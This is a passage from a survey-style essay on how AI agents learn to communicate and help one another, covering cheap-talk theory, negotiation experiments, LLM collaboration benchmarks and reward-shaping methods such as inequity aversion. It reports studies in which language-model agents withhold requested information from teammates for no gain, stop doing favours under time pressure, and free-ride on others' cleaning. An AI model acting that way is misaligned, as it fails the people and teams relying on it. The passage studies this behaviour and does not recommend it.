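The most useful comparison is with DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends. Most of the gain from 32 per cent with DDPG to 84 per cent with MADDPG probably comes from the better-informed critic.

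These are early results, and researchers have since made the task harder. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) used five landmarks and, in one version, dropped a quarter of the messages at random. When agents learn from stored experience, a symbol in an old episode may have meant something different when the speaker sent it. The paper's method relabels old messages to match the speaker's current habits, which seems to help the listener keep up when those habits change.

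### Signals that nobody uses

A speaker can send informative messages to a listener that ignores them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures signaling and listening separately. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour.

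Suppose the three colours in the landmark task are equally likely to be the target, and the speaker always names the right one. Its message then carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about the target. But if the listener always goes to the middle, the message carries no information about the listener's movements. Measuring only the speaker would still give the pair a perfect score for communication.

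The 2019 team found something similar in trained agents. Two agents exchanged symbols and then each chose an action, with rewards set by a table of random payoffs that changed every round. In games where each agent had two actions, the agents' messages were related to their own next actions, scoring 0.202 on the team's measure. When the team replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so that messages were useless, the messages the agents had sent still scored 0.198.

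The messages were related to the actions because one network chose both. Its inner layers sorted situations by which action to take, so the message tended to follow the action. Even when the researchers didn't train the part that produced messages, the score was 0.171. It fell to 0.028 when they used separate networks for actions and messages.

To detect listening, Lowe and colleagues propose changing the message and seeing what the receiver does. The test, called the causal influence of communication, works like this:

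1. Hold everything else that the receiver observes fixed.
2. Substitute each possible message in turn, and record the probability of each action the receiver might take.
3. Calculate how much the message reveals about the action, using Σ p(a, m) × log [p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m))], where a is the action and m the message.
4. Repeat this in many situations and average the results.

We should calculate a message's influence separately for each situation because the right response often depends on the context. A listener that receives the symbol for red should go left if the red landmark is on the left, and right if it's on the right. If we pooled all the layouts first, the symbol might appear to have no effect on which way the listener moves.

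Changing the message had almost no effect in 89 per cent of rounds in the games with two actions, and in 99.9 per cent of rounds in those with eight. But these agents had little to tell each other, because both could see the full payoff table. The experiment is good evidence that signals can mislead researchers, but weaker evidence of how often agents ignore messages they need.

Simpler tests have drawbacks. If adding a channel raises the reward, the agents are using it, but agents can also do well without talking by settling on a habit. Cutting the channel after training is a less reliable test, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages were meaningless. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also recommends testing causal influence.

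### Babel's changing partners

Agents that train together for thousands of episodes have time to develop a private code. Softmax's *Babel*, an online league running in 2026, gives four AI players only 24 rounds to do so. In each round they split into two pairs, each with a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees a scene with one of four shapes, one of four colours and a count from one to four, and sends one to eight symbols from an alphabet of 16. The listener must pick the scene from a line-up of four that includes a near miss. Both score if the listener picks correctly.

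Partners and roles rotate, so every player speaks to every other player once every six rounds, or four times per game. Each player also sees the alphabet in different symbols and a different order, so two copies of the same program can't agree in advance that the first symbol means red. They have to work out meanings from feedback during the game.

A player takes part in only 24 rounds, so it can't learn a separate word for each of the 64 possible scenes from its own exchanges. A code that describes shape, colour and count separately needs only 12 words, one for each value, and could let a player understand a description of a scene it had never met. The code also has to work with three different partners, because a player that used a different code with each would have only eight rounds to develop each one.

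Softmax's published ratings for the seven entrants ran from 900 to 1,053 in one snapshot, a much wider spread than in its Daycare league. Like the Daycare ratings, these don't show how often the players succeed. A success rate well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing would be good evidence of communication, because the listener has only the message to distinguish the target from the other scenes. Swapping messages between rounds would then show which symbols the listeners rely on.

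### When the sender wants something different

A Babel speaker has no reason to lie to its listener, because both score from the same correct choice. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and don't commit anyone to anything. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey less information the more the sender's interests differ from the receiver's.

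In a simple version of their model, an informed player needs an amount of help t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The helper wants to provide exactly t, but the informed player wants a little more, t + b. Each player's loss is the square of the difference between the help provided and the amount that player wants.

Exact requests don't work here because, if the helper believed them, the informed player would ask for t + b instead of t. If the helper expected this and subtracted b, the informed player would have a reason to exaggerate more.

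Vaguer messages can still work. Suppose b is 0.1 and there are just two messages, "a little" and "a lot". Let x be the need at which the informed player switches from one to the other. The helper responds with the average need in each range, which is x/2 for "a little" and (1 + x)/2 for "a lot". At the switching point, the informed player must be indifferent, so x + 0.1 has to lie halfway between the two responses:

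x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = 0.3

The helper therefore provides 0.15 or 0.65. An informed player who needs 0.29 would like 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. The player truthfully says "a little" because exaggerating would bring too much help.

In general, the largest number of messages that can keep distinct meanings is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Difference in interests (b) | Most messages with distinct meanings | Helper's typical error |
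|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. If the message can have only one meaning, it gives the helper no information, so the helper always provides 0.5.

These figures are for the best case. Whatever b is, the players can also get stuck where the sender's messages are meaningless and the receiver ignores them, because neither gains by changing alone. This happened with the speakers and listeners of 2017, even though b was zero.

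### Bargaining over hidden values

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent valued each type of item from 0 to 10 and couldn't see the other's values. They took turns proposing a split until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and earned nothing if they ran out of turns. The number of turns varied between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit one agent could wait until the end and make an unfair offer that its partner had to accept to earn anything.

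The researchers compared two ways of communicating. In one, agents saw each other's proposals, which were binding once accepted. In the other, proposals were hidden and agents exchanged strings of symbols with no preset meaning. An agent's message could therefore differ from its proposal, and its partner could accept a division without seeing it. Self-interested agents learned from their own reward, and prosocial agents learned from the sum of both agents' rewards.

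The scores show the pair's total reward as a share of the highest possible total:

| What the agents could exchange | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The self-interested agents did not benefit from sending symbols. Their messages were mostly one repeated symbol, and they proposed taking everything. They did benefit from seeing each other's proposals, and they learned to give up items they valued less.

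Prosocial agents learned to use the symbols, but they had less room to improve because they already reached 0.95 without them. In one game there were four peppers, five cherries and a strawberry. The first agent proposed to keep the cherries and the strawberry, which it valued at 9. The second agent, which valued the strawberry at 10, replied with a string of symbols. The first agent then proposed to keep only the cherries, which gave a total of 73, the highest possible.

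In general, the second agent shared its values with the first. A program that read the messages could identify 81 per cent of the second agent's values but only 26 per cent of the first agent's, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The agents' roles initially differed only in who went first, but they learned to act as speaker and listener.

Cao and colleagues suggest that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. They cite Crawford and Sobel as having shown that no communication should be expected once interests differ by a finite amount. That overstates the 1982 result, since two messages can still convey information in the example above when b is 0.1. Cao and colleagues' agents had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't punish a partner for lying. The researchers acknowledge that repeated play might give self-interested agents a reason to be truthful.

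Prosocial agents can be exploited, too. In another experiment, the researchers trained one self-interested agent with a community of ten partners, five of them prosocial. When the agents could exchange only symbols, the self-interested agent averaged the highest possible personal reward against the prosocial partners.

### Several people sharing one helper

An ordinary assistance game avoids these conflicts by giving the human and the robot the same reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that serves several people with different preferences. The robot tries to maximise some combination of their rewards, such as the total, but each person cares only about their own and may therefore act in a way that misrepresents what they want.

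Suppose a robot cook serves whichever dish gets the most requests, and picks at random if there is a tie. Ana values curry at 0.5, pasta at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. There are two other diners, and one asks for pasta and the other for soup. If Ana asks for curry, there is a three-way tie and her expected value is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.33. If she lies and asks for pasta, the cook serves pasta and she gets 0.4, which is better for her.

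This problem is hard to avoid. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard to robots that learn from what people do. Suppose people care far less about their own demonstrations than about what the robot does afterwards. If the robot's rule has no random element, someone's best strategy will depend on what the others do, unless the rule limits the robot to two outcomes or lets one person decide.

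Lying becomes less attractive if people experience the outcome they demonstrate. Suppose Ana shows the robot what she likes by eating a dish herself. If she eats curry, she gets 0.5 now and expects 0.33 from the robot's meal, a total of 0.83. Eating pasta gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80, so she does better by being honest. But if she valued pasta at 0.45 and soup at 0.05, eating pasta would give her 0.90, and she would again do better by lying.

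More demonstrations make lying more expensive. Let R be the value of a person's favourite option and Δ the difference between it and the next best. If a person gives T demonstrations and chooses the favourite in a share γ of them, each of the other (1 − γ)T demonstrations costs at least Δ. The most a person can gain from the robot's single action is R. Lying this often is therefore never worthwhile if

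(1 − γ) × T × Δ > R, which means T > R / ((1 − γ) × Δ).

If R = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and Ana has to give more than ten demonstrations, it is never worthwhile for her to show her favourite less than half the time. That is enough if the cook counts only the dish each person chooses most often.

However, this calculation assumes that the robot acts only once. If it served 100 meals after the demonstrations, Ana could gain up to 100 times as much by misleading it, and the same argument would require more than 1,000 demonstrations. In practice, people could easily spend more time giving demonstrations to prove their honesty than being helped.

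Fewer demonstrations have a smaller effect. Fickinger and colleagues compared announcing preferences with demonstrating them for three people and three options, when people demonstrate for as long as the robot acts. They reported that people could manipulate the outcome by announcing but not by demonstrating in one ninth of cases. There were no cases where people could manipulate it only by demonstrating.

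Honest demonstrations may still not show the robot how much people value the options they didn't choose. Suppose two diners value curry at 0.51 and soup at 0.49, while a third values soup at 1 and curry at 0. All three honestly eat their favourite, and curry wins by two to one, even though it is worth 1.02 to the group and soup is worth 1.98. The researchers suggest a partial remedy, in which the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. This encourages people to reveal their second and third choices.

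### Does a ready-made language close the gap?

Large language models learn language from enormous numbers of examples, so they don't need to invent a code. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can use language to guide someone else. In its telecom section, a customer, played by another language model, has a problem such as mobile data that doesn't work. The agent can look up the account and change account settings, but only the customer can check the phone or switch off airplane mode. The agent has 13 tools and the customer has 30. The two pass a task if the phone works at the end.

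The agent has to work out the cause of the phone's problem and explain each step to a customer who knows little about the solution. Both have an interest in fixing the phone, so the test doesn't measure honesty.

On average, GPT-4.1 solved 34 per cent of the 114 tasks, o4-mini 42 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 per cent. In the retail section, where only the agent has tools, GPT-4.1 solved 74 per cent.

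To separate planning from communication, the researchers also gave the agent a summary of the problem and control of all the tools, including the customer's. GPT-4.1 did 18 percentage points better this way and o4-mini did 25 points better. Adding these gains to the original scores gives a rough breakdown:

| | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the customer | 34% | 42% |
| Additional tasks solved when the agent controls everything | 18% | 25% |
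| Still unsolved | 48% | 33% |

Both models lost more tasks to problems that remained when they had no customer to guide than to communication and coordination, which Barres and colleagues emphasise as bottlenecks. The middle row may overstate the losses from communication, because removing the customer also removes the customer's own mistakes. In three of 50 conversations checked, the simulated customer made errors that prevented success.

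In a further test, the agent received the full list of steps for both sides, so it only had to get the customer to do their part. Both models improved, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. When the agent had to work with the customer, success fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The advantage of having the agent control everything also shrank on longer tasks, which suggests that planning had become the main problem there.

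By 2026, models had almost solved the telecom tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects scores, lists GPT-5.4 at 98.9 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 per cent, which is fewer than one failure in 114 tasks on average. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the benchmark's maintainers have corrected more than 75 airline and retail tasks but left the telecom tasks unchanged, so easier tasks don't explain the improvement. Better simulated customers might explain some of it, since the original study used GPT-4.1 as the customer and *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6.

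Retail is now the harder section, with a top score of 91.9 per cent on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*. This reverses the 2025 order, so giving the customer tools no longer makes a task especially difficult for the best models. But a phone with a small set of settings is an easy test of communication, because the customer's tools report exactly what happened. Barres and colleagues also say that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, who may misunderstand instructions in ways the expert doesn't expect.

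### Knowing what to ask for

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits a kitchen between two agents. One has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender, while the other has the pot, the oven and the place to deliver food. They can pass things across a counter, but only one of them knows the recipe. They talk in ordinary language, and an agent making a request must also specify the action it wants.

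The benchmark has 30 recipes in six levels of difficulty. Pairs of the same model tried each recipe ten times, with a time limit of one and a half times what the fastest possible solution takes.

| Level | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| 2 | 86% | 76% | 2% |
| 3 | 68% | 56% | 0% |
| 4 | 34% | 22% | 0% |
| 5 | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| 6 | 4% | 6% | 0% |

Ten human participants achieved near-perfect results at every level, so the recipes were possible within the rules.

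Most of the models were better at responding to requests than at making them. An agent might understand "put the apple on the counter", while its partner failed to realise that it needed an apple. Sun and colleagues found that bad requests were the main bottleneck, since even a cooperative partner can't do much with a bad request.

Longer recipes give agents more chances to fail. If each request had a 90 per cent chance of being right, all five requests in a sequence would be right only 59 per cent of the time. But the models also became less accurate with each successive request. Rewriting the recipes so that each step matched a single action raised accuracy but did not stop this decline. When the researchers moved a later step to the beginning, models that had struggled with it did much better. The models therefore struggled mostly to keep track of the recipe, which is closer to a failure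 of planning than of language.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) used the same recipes in an open kitchen, where both agents can reach everything and know the full recipe. Nearly every attempt succeeded, so the study counted how many dishes the agents delivered in 50 steps. Its own method averaged 6.47 dishes at level 1 and 1.20 at level 6. These results don't show whether newer models have solved the original problem, because the study removed the divisions that made the agents depend on each other and used a different time limit.

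In other recent tests, models that speak the same language still differ widely in how well they work together. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), when models were paired with copies of themselves, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 72 per cent of joint tasks and GPT-4.1 in 23 per cent. The order of the models in a pair could also matter. Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1 succeeded 69 per cent of the time in one order and 49 per cent in the other.

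*AgentWorld* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, on 100 long tasks and variants of them. It found that more communication didn't mean better collaboration. It also measured how much of what the agents did causally contributed to success, and scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.320. Failed tasks count as zero, so a low score could come from wasted effort or from frequent failure.

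## Why would the more able agent help at its own cost?

An agent that fails to help may not know what its partner needs, or it may know but have no reason to help. The partner doesn't get what it needs in either case, so researchers have to remove one obstacle at a time to find out which one is preventing help.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight widely used language models on tasks that required information held by other agents. The agents could ask each other for this information and send it without penalty. The instructions told them to maximise the group's success, but some models still withheld or delayed information without gaining anything by it. Not knowing what a partner needs can't explain this when the partner has asked for exactly that.

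*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) instead varies how much an agent gives up by helping. Agents had their own tasks but could also do favours for others. The favour rate was 86 per cent with 15 turns per task and 43 per cent with eight. It fell to zero with four, although the agents still completed 98 per cent of their own tasks. An explicit instruction to help where possible raised the rate to 87 per cent with the same four turns, so the agents had already been able to help. They volunteered 93 per cent of those favours, so they could recognise a need without a direct request.

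### Four kinds of motive

Suppose that helping costs the helper c and brings its partner b. A self-interested helper with no other incentive never helps, however large b is. Four changes could give it a reason:

| Source of motive | The helper gains when | If c = 2 and b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | b > c | it helps |
| Coupled rewards, returning a share k of the partner's gain | k × b > c | it helps if k is above 0.67 |
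| A payment p from the partner | p > c | any payment between 2 and 3 suits both |
| An added concern w for the partner's reward | w × b > c | it helps if w is above 0.67 |

Coupling and concern work the same way mathematically, but coupling is part of the game, while designers add concern during training. In Daycare, for example, the child's tantrums are a form of coupling that gives the parent a reason to feed the child. Concern can make an agent give up reward that would have counted in a test.

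A helper that doesn't know what the other agent wants can lose its reason to help, as Daycare's parent can. If it brings the right thing only half the time, the expected benefit in the example falls from 3 to 1.5, so helping is no longer worthwhile even under a shared reward. Only a payment that doesn't depend on results would be unaffected.

### Prosocial training and the lazy agent

Agapiou and colleagues found that prosocial agents, which all learn from the group's average reward, did worse overall in Melting Pot than self-interested ones, even though sharing rewards this way seems like a simple way to give the more able agent a motive to help.

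The prosocial agents did better in several social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted to act selfishly but all do badly if everyone does. In Clean Up, players earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. Only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random in this game. They also did best in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and in two versions of Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if players leave some on the trees.

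Agapiou and colleagues blame the poor overall result partly on credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. Suppose an action always earns an agent one extra apple, while each other player has a 50 per cent chance of eating an apple at the same moment. An agent that sees only its own reward can tell that the action works after trying it and the alternative once each. If it sees only the group's total, the others' luck obscures the difference. For the difference to reach twice its standard error, the agent would need to try each action about eight times in a group of five, and about 30 times in a group of sixteen. Real games are harder because cleaning a river produces apples only later, and somewhere else.

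A shared reward can also produce lazy agents. If one agent learns to do the work, the others receive the same reward for doing nothing, and they may never discover how much more they could contribute.

The low average may have other causes. In a purely competitive game, one player's gain is another's loss, so the group's average reward is always zero and an agent can't learn from it. The tests also pair agents with strangers, and an agent that has trained only with altruists may give too much to partners that don't reciprocate.

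*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether partial sharing works better. The study rebuilt nine social dilemmas to run much faster, and varied the weight that each agent's training reward gave to the others' rewards. At a weight of 0 an agent counts only its own reward, and at 1 it counts every player's reward equally. With two players and a weight of 0.5, each agent keeps two thirds of its own reward and gives a third to its partner.

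| Average return by weight on others | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Clean Up, agents did best when they kept some interest in their own reward. Guo and colleagues think this made credit assignment easier. The best weight is uncertain because results at 0.5 and 0.75 varied a lot between runs. In Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value when players give them away, any reduction in sharing lowered the return considerably.

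Full sharing beat pure self-interest in all nine SocialJax games. This doesn't contradict the Melting Pot average, because SocialJax contains only social dilemmas and these returns come from agents playing with their training partners.

### Growing someone else's favourite berry

In Allelopathic Harvest, another Melting Pot game, players can all gain by growing a berry that half of them like less. Eight of the sixteen players prefer red berries and eight prefer green. A player earns 2 for a favourite berry and 1 for any other. The field has 348 plants, which start out equally divided among red, green and blue, and players can replant unripe berries in any colour.

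At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b, where b is the number of plants of its colour. A colour with b plants therefore produces about 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b² berries per step, if players eat each berry as soon as it ripens. Doubling the number of plants of one colour quadruples its crop. If all players also eat equal shares of every colour, a 2,000-step episode gives:

| Field | Berries per player | Reward for a red-lover | Reward for a green-lover |
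|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 25.2 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Half red, half green | 37.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| All green | 75.7 | 75.7 | 151.4 |

Making the whole field one colour triples the harvest. A red-lover's average berry is worth only 1 in a green field, compared with 4/3 in the three-way split, so its reward rises by a factor of 3 ÷ 4/3 = 2.25. Even players who don't get their preferred colour therefore do much better than they would if nobody planted anything.

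But red-lovers may lose reward on the way to a green field. Suppose the players have replaced all the blue plants and the field is half red and half green. As green spreads further, a red-lover's reward falls from 56.8 to 50.5, and it recovers only when five sixths of the plants are green. If each group eats only its own favourite, a red-lover earns 75.7 in the half-and-half field, the same as in an all-green one. It then has no reason to let the field turn green, although doing so would double the green-lovers' reward.

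Planting also benefits players who don't plant. At the start of an episode, turning one blue plant red adds about 1.2 to the group's total reward, but the planter receives only 0.15 of this, even if it prefers red. An average player takes about nine steps to earn that much, so planting is still worthwhile if it is quick. But the Melting Pot agents discounted later rewards, and at their discount rate the same planting is worth less than half a step of eating.

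*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) describes two stages in this problem. At first, players hold back because they fear that too few others will join in. Once most are contributing, those who still hold back do so because they can benefit from the others' work.

*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) separated these obstacles in the original version of the game, which had 24 players, five colours and a different ripening rule. When the field started all yellow, players with four different favourites left it that way and ate as much as the game allowed. Differences in taste therefore did no harm once a colour was established.

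When the field started with five colours and all players had the same favourite, planting stalled once about 58 per cent of the plants were that colour. All players would have gained from more planting, but each did better by leaving it to others. When four equal groups each preferred a different colour, players often replanted one another's plants, and rewards were lowest.

Some agents learned to help another group. In one long run with a group of eleven players and three smaller groups, two of the smaller groups gradually switched to planting the largest group's colour. They learned this by trial and error, with no built-in planning or rule about compromise. Coupled rewards were enough to motivate the switch, but only once the population leaned clearly towards one colour.

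Prosocial training would remove the conflict between red-lovers and green-lovers, since an all-red field and an all-green field are worth the same to the group. The players would still have to settle on one. Agapiou and colleagues don't list this game among those where prosocial agents did better.

### One model does the cleaning

Language models also stop contributing in games like these, even when they know how to contribute. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in a version of Clean Up where five agents had to find out which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. The agents played the same map five times and could keep notes between games, but they couldn't talk to each other.

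In the first two games, the agents discovered nearly all the tool rules they would ever learn. In teams of five copies of the same model, cleaning then usually became concentrated among fewer agents. Guo and colleagues measure this with an effective number of cleaners, which is 5 if all contribute equally and 2.5 if one agent does 60 per cent of the cleaning and the others do 10 per cent each. The number fell over time for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which seems to have learned the tools late. One agent wrote in its notes that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

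The researchers also put five different models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the single-model teams, did a growing share of the cleaning while two others almost stopped. Its notes show that it noticed this. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Claude's return was far lower than when it worked with copies of itself.

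This looks like an able agent helping at its own cost, but Claude may have been acting in its own interest. Nobody can eat unless someone cleans, so Claude might have earned even less if it had stopped cleaning. The comparison with a team of Claudes can't show which is true, because it changes Claude's partners as well as its behaviour. The experiment also used only three sampled sets of rules.

In a version of Commons Harvest, where helping meant leaving apples to regrow, Claude stopped helping after learning that the others would eat whatever it left. The mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as teams of the weaker models did. Although a single agent can keep a river usable by cleaning it, Claude couldn't protect the apples from four other agents by eating less.

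### Guilt and envy

Designers can instead give an agent a reason to care about how its reward compares with others'. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from behavioural economics in which agent i's reward rᵢ becomes

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums are over the other N − 1 players. The α term penalises an agent for falling behind the others, and the β term penalises it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt.

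Suppose one of two players has more apples and gives one away. This costs it 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so it gains if β is above 0.5. In a game that unfolds over time, players may eat at different moments, so the researchers compare running totals that fade:

eₜ = γλ × eₜ₋₁ + rₜ

γ is the discount factor, and λ controls how fast past rewards fade. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, each apple adds a total of about nine times its reward to the comparison as it fades. With these values, a β of about 0.05 is enough to make giving worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues found that β = 0.05 and α = 5 worked best in their experiments.

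One of their games is a nearly exact test of whether a better-placed agent will give something up. Two players are in separate rooms, and one has all the apples. That player can press a button that sends every apple it hasn't eaten to the other room. Ordinary agents kept their apples, as selfish players would, while agents with guilt pressed the button significantly more often.

In a version of Clean Up, groups of five agents with guilt found a solution in which two of them did much of the cleaning. Cleaning grows apples for others to eat, so an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning. Envy didn't help. An envious agent could fine the others, but *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a fine doesn't show them what to do instead.

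Envy worked better in a version of Commons Harvest, where agents only had to eat less. One envious agent out of five was enough, because it fined the others when they took too much. Each fine took 1 point of reward from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, so the fines used up much of the group's gain. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy penalties, the benefits disappeared. This suggests that the penalties worked partly by easing the credit assignment problem, since they gave agents earlier feedback on actions with distant consequences.

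Agents that have guilt are easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when enough of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues also warn that designers must choose carefully which agents get which preferences when the game itself produces unequal outcomes.

### When equal rewards are the wrong target

An aversion to inequality can misfire in such games, as in the earlier example of the prisoner with a previous conviction. Demir and colleagues show how this affects learning in a version of Commons Harvest where five agents earn 1.5 for each apple and five earn 0.5. If each agent eats ten apples, the low earners have 5 each and the high earners have 15.

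With the researchers' setting of α = 3, the basic inequity formula subtracts 3/9 × 5 × 10, or about 16.7, from each low earner's reward because it has earned less than others. This reduces a reward of 5 to −11.7, although no agent has behaved badly. In the experiment, the low earners stopped moving altogether. Eating more would still have increased their reward under the formula, but they probably failed to learn this because they kept receiving large penalties that they could do little about.

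A similar method, social value orientation (SVO), penalises agents when the ratio between their own reward and the others' departs from a target. When the target was equality, low earners zapped high earners with a beam that removes a player from the game for 25 steps. The low earners used the beam no more often than the high earners did, but aimed it at players whose absence would narrow the reward gap.

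Equality can also be a poor target when the players have equal roles. In Clean Up, rewards are equal even if nobody cleans and nobody eats. When Guo and colleagues used SVO in the SocialJax version of the game, agents that aimed for equal rewards earned an average of 51, while those that aimed to favour others earned 1,411.

Demir and colleagues' remedy makes three changes to inequity aversion and SVO:

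1. It rescales each agent's running total to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values that agent has reached so far.
2. It multiplies the social penalty by a weight for each type of agent, so that designers can demand more from those with more influence.
3. It replaces constant access to everyone's rewards with estimates, which agents update and exchange when they can see each other.

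The researchers tested the new versions against the originals and against ordinary self-interested agents. They used two unequal variants each of Commons Harvest and Coins, the game in which taking a partner's coin harms the partner. In one variant of Coins, one player earned 0.5 per coin and the other earned 1.5. The high earner lost 3 when its partner took one of its coins, and the low earner lost 1.

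Over ten training runs per method, the self-interested agents in this game took coins of both colours and averaged a return of about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, but the high earner in particular still took its partner's coins. With the new version, both players learned to collect only their own. In Commons Harvest with unequal apple values, the new version stopped the low earners from singling out the high earners and made the harvest last longer. Demir and colleagues present the returns as learning curves, so the exact size of the gains is hard to state.

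It is also unclear how much each change contributed. Players in Coins can see the whole board, so replacing shared information with estimates can't explain the improvement there. The weights may matter a lot. The researchers set them at 4 for the low earner and 12 for the high earner when they tested the new version of inequity aversion in Coins. They suggest that future agents could learn the weights, which designers currently have to choose in advance.

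Because rescaling ignores differences between roles, it can also hide the disadvantages that help is meant to overcome. Suppose the child in Daycare has never had more than one fruit at a time because it can't reach the trees. One fruit then counts as the top of its range, so the parent could have ten times as much and see no unfairness.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

A partner can also pay for help. Demir and colleagues mention earlier work on agents that reward each other or agree on contracts. Payment is straightforward if the payer can see what it is buying, but often it can't. CORE Econ's *The firm and its employees*, a textbook unit, notes that workers often know things that managers don't.

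Softmax's *Firm*, an online league running in 2026, turns this problem into a game. One AI player manages a factory and four others each run a machine for eight ten-hour shifts. Only the manager knows how much the firm can sell, while only the worker at a machine can see its condition and how many hours they spend running it, maintaining it or doing nothing. The manager decides what each machine should make, how much revenue to put into a pool for the workers (up to 60 per cent) and how to split the pool. It can also send one short memo per shift. All its decisions take effect one shift late.

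A healthy machine makes about two units an hour, and each sells for $10 if there is demand, so an hour's work brings in $20. If the pool is 30 per cent of that and four workers share it equally, each receives $20 × 0.30 ÷ 4 = $1.50, even if only one of them worked. An hour of effort costs the worker who makes it $1.50, so that worker is no better or worse off than if they had done nothing.

The hour creates $18.50 of value after the cost of effort, but the worker has no reason to work it. At 31 per cent, the worker would gain five cents and the firm would keep $13.80, so even a manager who wants only profit should pay slightly more than 30 per cent.

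Running a machine lowers its condition by 3 points an hour, and an hour of maintenance restores 6, so a worker must spend half an hour on maintenance for every hour of running to keep the machine from wearing out. If maintenance takes as much effort as running, each productive hour costs the worker $2.25, and the pool would have to exceed 45 per cent to cover this. A manager who pays just enough to keep the machines running may therefore pay too little to keep them in repair.

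Suppose a machine made 10 units in the last ten-hour shift instead of the usual 20. Its worker may have run a healthy machine for five hours and been idle for the other five, or run a worn machine for all ten hours at one unit an hour. Softmax doesn't publish how wear affects output, so this example assumes that wear can halve it. Both explanations predict exactly 10 units, so by Bayes' rule the output doesn't change the manager's belief about which is true.

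Guessing wrong can make things worse. If the manager blames the worker and cuts its share, the worker gains by doing nothing. Output then falls again, which seems to confirm the manager's suspicion. A worn machine can also make its worker idle without any pay cut:

| Pool, shared equally | Pay per hour on a healthy machine | Pay per hour at half output |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.50 | $0.75 |
| 40% | $2.00 | $1.00 |
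| 60% | $3.00 | $1.50 |

At 40 per cent, a worker should run a healthy machine but leave a half-worn one alone, unless it expects to benefit from the repair. Even at the 60 per cent limit, running the half-worn machine only makes up for the effort.

The manager can learn more from changes in output over several shifts. Ten hours of running lowers a machine's condition by 30 points, so wear should reduce output gradually, while a worker can stop suddenly after a pay cut. The manager can also raise a worker's share. Output should recover as soon as the higher pay takes effect if the machine is healthy, but it may fall further at first if the machine is worn, because a worker who now wants to repair it has to stop running it. The manager has only eight shifts to try this, and its orders arrive late. Asking the worker might not help, since an idle worker would have a reason to blame the machine.

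The league's ratings don't show whether any manager solves this problem, because the game assigns roles at random and an entrant can do well by being a good worker. In one snapshot, the two leading entrants, both submitted by the same person, had ratings of about 1,100, and the other five ranged from 942 to 996. A more direct test would let the same manager see the machines' condition in half of its games and compare the firm's profits with and without that information.

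## How far does learned help carry over to many goals and unfamiliar partners?

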